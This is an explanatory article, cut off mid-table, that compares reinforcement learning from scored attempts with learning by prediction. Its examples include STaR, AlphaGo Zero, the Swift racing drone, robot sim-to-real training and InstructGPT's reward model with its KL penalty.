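# Reinforcement learning on a model's own scored outputs, compared with learning from existing data

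## Learning by predicting existing text and learning from scored attempts

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers train such models in two main ways. In the first, the model learns to predict existing text. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, something outside the model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Most current systems are trained first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning. Both methods change the network by nearly the same arithmetic, but they differ in where the data come from and in how much a single example can contribute.

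### Predicting existing text

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 50,000 and GPT-4 has about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Given some text, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

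Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. A training program goes through a very large body of text and compares the network's probabilities at each position with the token that comes next. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the amount of text for today's leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. This stage produces a base model.

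The usual measure of progress is the pretraining loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the true next token of text it has not seen. Other names for it are cross-entropy and log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With some invented probabilities it goes like this:

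| Text so far | True next token | Model's probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 5% | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 20% | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.84. A model that gave every true token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" from 2% to 4%, the third term falls to 3.22 and the average to 2.61. "Coffee" would have been an equally sensible ending, but the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that appear in the data.

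Supervised fine-tuning is further training with the same objective on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The answers may come from people or from another model, and training on another model's answers is a form of distillation.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Training repeats four steps.

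The loop starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes one complete output, called an attempt (or, in some papers, a rollout or trajectory). Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt leads to different attempts. Without this variation, there would be no better or worse attempts to choose between.

A scorer then gives the attempt a number, the reward. The scorer can be the rules of a game, an answer key, a test program, a laboratory measurement, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict the ratings people would give. The scorer does not have to contain a correct solution or a way to produce one.

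The third step turns the reward into an advantage by subtracting the expected reward, called the baseline. A simple way to estimate the baseline is to sample several attempts at the same prompt and average their rewards. GRPO, the algorithm behind many recent reasoning models, is based on this method. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the baseline is 0.25. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25.

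Finally the program updates the parameters. Write π(text) for the probability that the model gives to a text, and ∇ log π(text) for the direction in which to move the parameters so that this text becomes more likely. The updates for the two ways of learning are then:

Prediction: change in parameters = step size × ∇ log π(existing text)

Policy gradient: change in parameters = step size × advantage × ∇ log π(the model's own attempt)

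Learning by prediction always raises the log probability of the text it is given. The policy gradient raises the log probability of an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers that of an attempt with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the whole family of policy-gradient algorithms to multiplying the direction that makes an output more likely by a number for how good the output was.

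The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible outputs y, where π(y) is the model's probability of producing y and R(y) is the reward. The gradient is the sum of R(y) × ∇π(y). Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇ log π(y), that sum is also the average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y) over outputs drawn from the model, which a program can estimate by sampling. The calculation uses only the value of the reward, not how it would change if the output changed slightly, so the scorer can be a person, a compiler or a chemical assay.

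Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this rule REINFORCE and proved that its average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. A single update, based on one or a few attempts, can still point in such a direction, and much of the later work on these algorithms aims to reduce that noise. The simplest method is to subtract a baseline, which, as Lambert explains, reduces the variation between updates without changing their average.

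### One update with three possible answers

Suppose a model is asked "What is 7 × 8?" and gives probabilities of 50% to "54", 30% to "56" and 20% to "63". The reward is 1 for "56" and 0 for the others, so the expected reward is 0.3, which serves as the baseline.

McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the update rule for such a case. Every answer has a preference score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. After an attempt, the preference for the sampled answer changes by step size × advantage × (1 − its probability). The preference for each other answer changes by step size × advantage × its probability, with the opposite sign. This example uses a step size of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice. If the model answers "56", the advantage is 0.7, so the preference for "56" rises by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,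 while those for "54" and "63" fall by 0.35 and 0.14. The table gives the resulting probabilities, along with those after the model gives either wrong answer and those after a supervised step in which "56" is the text to predict.

| Answer | Before | Supervised step on "56" | Model answered "56" | Model answered "54" | Model answered "63" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 50.0% | 28.3% | 34.7% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
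| 56 | 30.0% | 56.4% | 48.2% | 33.8% | 30.8% |
| 63 | 20.0% | 15.3% | 17.1% | 21.9% | 14.8% |

In the last column, the model answered "63" and that answer became less likely, but most of the freed probability went to "54", which is also wrong. A failed attempt lowers the probability of one answer without showing which answer is right. Averaged over the model's three possible answers, one reinforcement learning step raises the probability of "56" from 30% to about 37.5%, while the supervised step raises it to 56.4%.

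The average push on the preference for "56" is 0.21 under reinforcement learning and 0.7 under supervised learning. The ratio between them, 0.3, is exactly the model's initial chance of producing the right answer. For a model that found the answer once in 100,000 attempts, the average push under reinforcement learning would be 100,000 times weaker than under supervised learning. Supervised learning is therefore much faster when someone can supply the right answer. Reinforcement learning is worth using when nobody has a good answer to copy, or when the answer is known but the way to reach it is not.

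### What follows from the two updates

Pretraining uses text by other writers, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs. Training on attempts by the current version of the model is called on-policy learning. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares it to playing chess without a coach, and compares imitating an expert to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. A model trained only on expert solutions has seen few examples of recovery from its own typical errors. An early mistake therefore puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make further mistakes, and these compound over a long output. On-policy attempts include the situations that follow the model's own mistakes.

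The two methods also treat mistakes differently. Pretraining on a web page that contains a wrong sum makes the wrong sum more likely, because the loss does not distinguish errors from truths. Reinforcement learning makes a failed attempt less likely, but the simpler algorithms apply one advantage to every token of the attempt. A failed solution with nine sound steps and one slip therefore loses probability at all ten, and a solution that succeeds by luck gains probability at its faulty steps too. Thinking Machines gives the example of an arithmetic problem where the model can learn that "21" is wrong without learning whether the error was in the order of operations or in the addition. It takes many attempts for training to favor the sound steps, which appear more often in successes.

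Unlike a fixed body of text, attempts change as the model improves. If the model always or never solves a problem, every attempt at it has an advantage of zero and contributes nothing to training. Developers therefore need a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Old attempts also become less useful, because the policy gradient is an average over the current model's outputs. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) reuse slightly old attempts by weighting each with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they clip that ratio to prevent large updates. For language models, this works only when the two probabilities are close. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that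 trains on them can make a run collapse.

Whether a model can surpass the text it learned from depends on what its training objective rewards. Prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies in the text, so the objective favours copying what people write. This doesn't strictly limit the model to human ability, since it can combine the knowledge of writers who never met. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative claims only that models that learn mainly from human text reach the human range more easily than they exceed it. A reward doesn't depend on matching human text, so an attempt better than anything in the training text scores higher. Learning from rewards is limited by what the model can produce by chance and by the quality of the scorer. If a bad attempt can get a high score, the update makes bad attempts more likely.

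### Training only on correct attempts

Expert iteration is a simple compromise between the two methods. The model makes attempts, a filter discards the wrong ones, and supervised fine-tuning on the rest produces the next version. In the original form of expert iteration, a slower "expert" procedure guides a fast "apprentice" model, which learns to imitate the expert and then replaces it in the next round.

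In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning. They started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. They showed the model about ten worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for every question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%. That was 12.5 points more than GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. They also tested the method on adding numbers with up to five digits. Before fine-tuning, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with examples. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums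 right across all lengths.

Training on the filtered attempts is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline. Wrong attempts drop out of the formula, and correct ones enter as ordinary text to predict. Zelikman and colleagues point this out, and note that STaR only approximates the policy gradient, because it uses the model's most likely output instead of random samples and makes many updates on the same batch. The method can also be described as prediction on a changed mixture of texts. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves this for the first round of STaR on a simple task, multiplying a row of plus and minus signs, where the model sometimes writes out the steps and sometimes answers at once. Suppose the model writes out the steps in 10 of 100 attempts and is always right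 when it does, and guesses in the other 90 and is right half the time. The filter keeps 10 worked solutions and 45 correct guesses, so worked solutions make up 18% of the new training data. If each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, that share rises to 31%, 47% and 64% over the next three rounds.

The method does not check the reasoning itself, as the 45 lucky guesses show. The model also learns nothing from its failures, so progress ends once it stops solving new problems. To address the second problem, Zelikman and colleagues used a step they called rationalization. For each failed question, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and then removed the hint from the training example. This works only where the answer is known. Researchers still use STaR as a standard of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026), for instance, describes it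 as often making calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, much worse.

### How much information a score carries

An argument from information theory suggests that reinforcement learning should be extremely inefficient. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass or fail score carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. Showing the model the correct answer provides −log₂ p bits.

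| Chance of success | Bits in a pass or fail score | Bits in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

A model gets only one score per attempt, so scored attempts provide much less information per token than existing text does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that each token of text provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. For reasoning models of 2025, it assumes that an attempt is more than 10,000 tokens long, so the score provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. The ratio between the two is about 30,000 to 1, and it is 100 times larger for tasks that take a software agent a million tokens. Thinking Machines applies the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million scored attempts. If each score provided a full bit, the entire training would have provided 5.3 million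 bits, which is less than a megabyte.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful the learned information is. The Oxford article acknowledges that the outcome of a task is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* develops this point into a full reply. Pretraining provides many bits, but most are about wording, and the few that are relevant to success at a given task are hard to pick out. A reward provides far fewer bits, all of them about success. The essay uses the same reasoning to explain why repeated fine-tuning on a model's own correct attempts does worse than the policy gradient, since the fine-tuning must fit every incidental token of those attempts. It gives no measurements for that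 comparison.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested a related prediction: if the useful signal in reinforcement learning is small and clean, a very small change to the model should be enough to store it. They froze the roughly 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained an add-on of only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with an add-on of the same size reached 83%. The 76% baseline should be treated with some caution, because another table in the paper lists the model before this training at 88.2% on the same problems. The gain on harder problems is more convincing. In a separate run, training 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all the parameters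 raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. A few bytes can hardly contain a method for solving equations, so most of what the model needed must already have been in it.

However, the number of bits does affect how much processor time training takes. Thinking Machines describe a method in which the model makes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but a stronger teacher model grades every token. They cite results from Qwen3's developers, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while teacher grading raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. Much more feedback per attempt gave a better result in about a tenth of the time, but only because a better model already existed to do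 the grading.

Both sides of the argument agree that a reward can improve an ability only if the model already succeeds occasionally, because scores carry almost no information when the success rate is near zero. Pretraining gives language models these early successes. In two-player games, a program can get them by playing against a copy of itself. It wins about half of the games that aren't drawn, whatever its skill level, so each of those results carries close to one bit of information even when the program starts with random moves.

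## AlphaGo Zero and simulated robots: attempts scored in a simulation

The board game Go allows an unusually direct comparison between the two ways of learning. A program can imitate human games from large archives. It can also play against itself, since the rules determine the winner. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind built a Go program that started from human games, then another that used no human games.

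### How the first AlphaGo used human games

The first AlphaGo had two neural networks, a policy network and a value network. The policy network gave each possible move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of human experts, much as a language model learns to predict the next token, and then refined it with the policy gradient. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, which it learned from games the policy network played against itself. During a match, the program used a tree search to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. The policy network narrowed down the moves to explore, and the value network helped judge the resulting positions.

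This program defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) then trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. They argued that expert data are often expensive or unavailable, and that even good expert data may limit what a program can learn. David Silver and Richard Sutton later extended this argument into a general case for learning from experience. AlphaGo Zero began with random parameters, so its first moves were random. The only knowledge of Go built into it was the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

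### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes a position and the few positions before it as input. It outputs a probability p for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board, and passing) and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts whether the player to move will win.

Before each move in training, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play, choosing the move with the highest score at each step. A move's score is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through it, plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a higher probability, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along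 the path. A move that starts with a low probability can therefore receive most of the visits if the network evaluates the positions it leads to as good.

The program turns each move's share of the visits into a second set of probabilities, s. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, because they include the results of looking ahead. The program draws its move from s, and later in the game takes the most visited move. The rules determine the winner at the end. The program then adds every position to the training data, with its search probabilities s and a result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

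Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ s log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities and the network's own, summed over all moves. A language model's pretraining loss has the same form, except that its target is the one token that actually comes next in the text instead of a full set of probabilities. In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and c is a constant, 0.0001. This term discourages large parameters, which reduces the risk that the network memorizes particular games.

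With some invented numbers, suppose that only three moves matter in a position:

| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Search probability s | Push on the move's preference (s − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 400 | 25% | −0.25 |
| B | 30% | 1,000 | 62.5% | +0.325 |
| C | 20% | 200 | 12.5% | −0.075 |

If the network predicted v = 0.2, the first term of the loss is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a defeat. The second term is 1.13, and it would fall to 0.90 if the network's move probabilities matched the search's exactly.

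In AlphaGo Zero, the result of a game trains the value prediction, which guides the search, and the search supplies the targets for the moves. The result therefore affects move probabilities only indirectly, whereas the policy gradient would use it to raise or lower them directly. This is a form of expert iteration, with the search as the slow expert and the network as the fast apprentice. It also gives the network much more information than a single score would. A game of 200 moves has one result but provides 200 sets of search probabilities to learn from, each covering every legal move.

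A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. To keep the quality of the games high, the program tested a new version of the network after every 1,000 updates. The new version played 400 games against the best one so far, and took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of them. The best version generated 25,000 games at a time, and training used the latest 500,000. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might try any move.

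### Results, and the same network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues carried out two training runs, the second with a larger network.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent in the final match | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result of 100 games | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The first run overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. In their match, AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's AI chips and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. AlphaGo Master, a harder opponent, used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed descriptions of the board. It beat the strongest human professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

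AlphaGo Zero also had a better type of network than AlphaGo Lee, so neither match isolates the effect of removing human data. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same collection of games, changing to the newer type of layer added over 600 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning 75% of games, so the better design alone would have won almost every game.

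A separate experiment comes closer to a fair test. DeepMind trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design for three days to predict human moves, using amateur games from the Go server KGS, and compared it with the network from the three-day self-play run. On professional games that neither had trained on, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-play network 49.0%. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player was beating it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. Even after 40 days of self-play, a larger network predicted only 51.3% of professional moves, though it played far better than any professional.

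This is the clearest early evidence that the two objectives produce different play, since beyond some level winning requires moves that people don't play. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The human games came from amateurs, so the same number of professional games might have produced a stronger imitator. The human-trained network also learned from only the chosen move in each position, while the other learned from a full set of search probabilities, and these richer targets may explain part of the difference.

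After forty days of training its network to imitate the search, AlphaGo Zero still played much better with the search than without it. In a tournament between the programs, the full program had a rating of 5,185. The network alone, choosing the most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3,144).

Three hours into the first run, the program played greedily for captures, like a human beginner. At 19 hours, its moves took account of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, a type of capturing sequence that human beginners learn early, only much later in training.

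### What made self-play work in Go

A program that applies the rules of Go correctly simulates the game exactly, so whatever wins in training also wins in a match. The search also depends on this accuracy, because it uses the rules to work out where each sequence of moves leads. At about 0.4 seconds per move, with many games running at once, AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, with no people involved in playing or scoring them.

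The third condition is an opponent that improves at the same pace. Because the program plays a copy of itself, its games stay close at every level and their results remain informative. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* reports that self-play also keeps the difficulty right for learning in simulated wrestling and football. The simulated robots learned to tackle and duck, although they were rewarded for simple goals, such as pushing the opponent out of a ring.

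DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used self-play to reach superhuman strength in chess and shogi as well as Go. In all three, both players see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to games of this kind. DeepMind later applied the combination of learning and search to mathematics with AlphaProof, where a proof checker takes the place of the rules of the game. For most physical tasks, nobody can write down the rules exactly.

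### Swift: a simulator corrected with real flights

In drone racing, pilots fly drones through a series of gates at more than 100 km/h while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone trained almost entirely in simulation and then raced against three human champions.

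Swift divides the problem into two parts. One part uses the camera and motion sensors to estimate where the drone is and how it is moving. The other is the policy, a small neural network that turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The policy copied no human flights. It learned with PPO from a reward with four parts at every time step:

- progress towards the centre of the next gate
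- keeping the next gate in the camera's view, which makes the position estimate more accurate
- smooth commands
- a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area, which also ended the attempt

Rewarding only race wins would have been closer to AlphaGo Zero, but a drone that flies at random almost never gets through a gate, let alone a full course. Rewarding each bit of progress gives an untrained drone something to learn from, but it also meant that the engineers, and not only the rules of racing, determined what counted as good flying. Training ran 100 simulated drones at once for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

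The policy then had to fly a real drone, and the simulator was wrong in two ways. Air flow around a fast drone is hard to calculate, so real accelerations differ from simulated ones. Motion blur also makes the onboard position estimate drift. To measure both errors, Kaufmann and colleagues flew the simulation-trained policy on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while external motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position. They built a statistical model of each error, added both models to the simulator, and trained the policy there for another 20 million steps. A second round of measuring and retraining changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

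The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The track had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres, and the first to complete three laps won. The pilots had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
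| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

Some of this advantage came from the hardware. Swift reacts in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and it has motion sensors, while a pilot on the ground cannot feel the drone accelerate, though the human pilots had faster cameras. Swift also flew tighter lines through the sharp turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it optimizes over a longer stretch of track than human pilots, who plan only about one gate ahead.

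Swift's weaknesses follow from what the simulator left out. The policy receives no information about the opponent, so it flies just as fast when it is far ahead and could fly more carefully. It never practised recovering from a crash, which human pilots can often do. A change in lighting can make its gate detector fail. In a commentary that Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarizes, the roboticist Guido de Croon added that it would also need to handle wind and less clearly marked gates. Swift reached champion level on one indoor track, with corrections measured on that track.

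### The gap between simulation and reality

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the sim-to-real gap as a mismatch between two functions. Given the robot's state and a command, the simulator calculates a different next state from the one that occurs in the real world. Each error may be tiny, but the next step starts from the wrong state, so errors can accumulate as they do in a model that only imitates. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it strengthens whatever scores well in the simulator, including movements that work only because the simulator is wrong.

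Swift's remedy was to measure the errors and correct them. The more common remedy, domain randomization, is to vary the simulator's physics. Each simulated robot gets its own mass, friction, motor strength and so on, and training maximizes the average reward over all of them. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), a robotics newsletter, gives the example of a humanoid whose left ankle has lost two-tenths of a millimetre to wear. If training covered a wide enough range of ankles, the policy has already practised with similar ones and can handle the wear even though no engineer measured it.

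The robot company Figure used this method to teach its humanoid to walk. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one network to control thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties, on varied terrain and with trips, slips and shoves. The simulation produced years of practice in a few hours. Figure reports that the network then controlled the real robot's walking with no further adjustment, helped by fast feedback on joint forces.

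Randomizing the simulator is not always enough. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with a policy trained under randomized physics and sensor errors. Both completed laps in an idealized simulator. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, the randomized policy could not finish a lap, while Swift finished in every setting. The test favoured Swift because its designers based the realistic sensor errors on the same real flights they had used to train it, and they acknowledge that this first comparison was not entirely fair. The other methods did better when given the same model of sensor errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably. A racing drone also has less room for error than a walking robot, and a policy that must work for many possible drones probably cannot fly any one of them at its limit.

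### Robot learning in 2026

Robots that handle objects are harder to train in simulation than robots that walk or fly. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering a nail. A floor is easy to simulate because it stays still, but a hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can produce a grip that fails on a real hammer. Ropes and half-full glasses are even harder to simulate. As an illustration, Lee cites a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand learned an awkward grip by trial and error. The experiment supports a slightly different point, since the hand never left the simulator and the awkwardness came from learning without human examples, not from a faulty transfer to reality.

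Robots can instead learn from human examples. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text exist, but says there is no comparable public stock of robot data, so companies have to make their own. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements, and a model then learns to predict the movements. The robot can physically make the recorded movements, but each recording takes up a robot's and a person's time, the operator usually cannot feel the object, and much of the data is unusable.

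Many developers now combine the two ways of learning. Tech Times reported in *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026) that Boston Dynamics did this for a football kick by its Atlas humanoid. The company recorded a human's movements, adapted them to the robot's body and then used reinforcement learning in simulation to make the kick work, fitting a year of practice into a day. The recording supplied the style of the movement and a starting point, so there was less to discover by trial and error.

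In *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the company Skild AI announced that its robot model S1 had learned football by playing against recent versions of itself. S1 had first learned from human videos, teleoperation and simulation. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) adds that it then practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human movement as a reference. Goals became the sole objective only after these drills, over more than 140 years of simulated play. Skild AI reports that S1 learned to shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall without separate rewards for these skills, and that it can play against people on a real robot.

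Skild AI compares its method to AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel because it also started from human data and improved through self-play. The company predicts that the method will take robots far beyond human ability, which it says a model trained on human data cannot exceed. As Humanoids Daily points out, Skild AI has not yet published the details of its training or of the transfer to real robots, and success at football does not show that the robots have become better at paid work.

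In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects the whole field to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards, because robots that only imitate are too unreliable and having people correct them on every new task would take too much labour. Vedder is confident that this reinforcement learning will happen in conventional physics simulators that engineers build from real scenes, and that the trained policy will then run on the real robot.

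Companies are already investing in the simulators this would require. World Labs's *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) explains that the AI company took over the simulation company SceniX in July 2026 to turn real robots and workplaces into virtual ones. Le Fil Robotique's *Passage à l'échelle de l'apprentissage par renforcement VLA sim-vers-réel* (2026) describes another approach, which starts with a policy trained by imitation and improves it with reinforcement learning in 3D scenes that a generative model creates. More scenes give a robot more varied practice, but a simulated kitchen that looks realistic may still have the wrong friction for a wet plate.

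Vedder's forecast depends on whether simulators can become accurate enough for handling objects. Timothy Lee agrees that robots improve quickly and cheaply wherever a task can be simulated, but he doubts that most economically valuable work can be, and does not expect general-purpose robots to be ready for wide commercial use in the next few years. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* gives his doubt some support, reporting that AI-powered robots still struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables. Lee thinks people's behaviour is even harder to simulate than any object, which also rules out practice in simulation for tasks whose success depends on how a person responds.

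## InstructGPT: attempts scored by human raters

People can judge whether a summary is clear or a reply is helpful, which a simulator cannot calculate, but they are too slow to score every attempt in a training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people therefore compare a limited number of outputs, and a reward model trained on these comparisons scores the attempts.

Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarize text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied it to a much wider range of requests. They started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict text from web pages and sometimes continued an instruction instead of carrying it out. When they asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog,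 GPT-3 wrote several more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, the model they trained from it, wrote the story.

### The three stages of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test. Some of the prompts came from these contractors and the rest from customers trying out earlier models.

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What the contractors did |
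|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | wrote an answer to each prompt |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | ranked the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers. In the second stage, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from these pairs. It was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a new final layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and answer instead of probabilities for the next token.

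In the third stage, the fine-tuned model answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and PPO used the scores to update the fine-tuned model. This stage used 256,000 attempts, about eight for each prompt, and needed no further human judgements.

### How comparisons become a score

The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

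probability that a person prefers A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

With rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. With rewards of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, but there the model predicts the next token instead of a choice between two answers.

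InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The reward models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

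Maximizing the reward alone would be risky. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and the trained model might settle on a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the natural log of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its starting probability, averaged over answers from the current model. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the model's answers are all ten times as likely as at the start, it is 2.3. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

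This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution keeps the starting model's probabilities but reweights them by the exponentiated reward. Here are some invented numbers for three answers:

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
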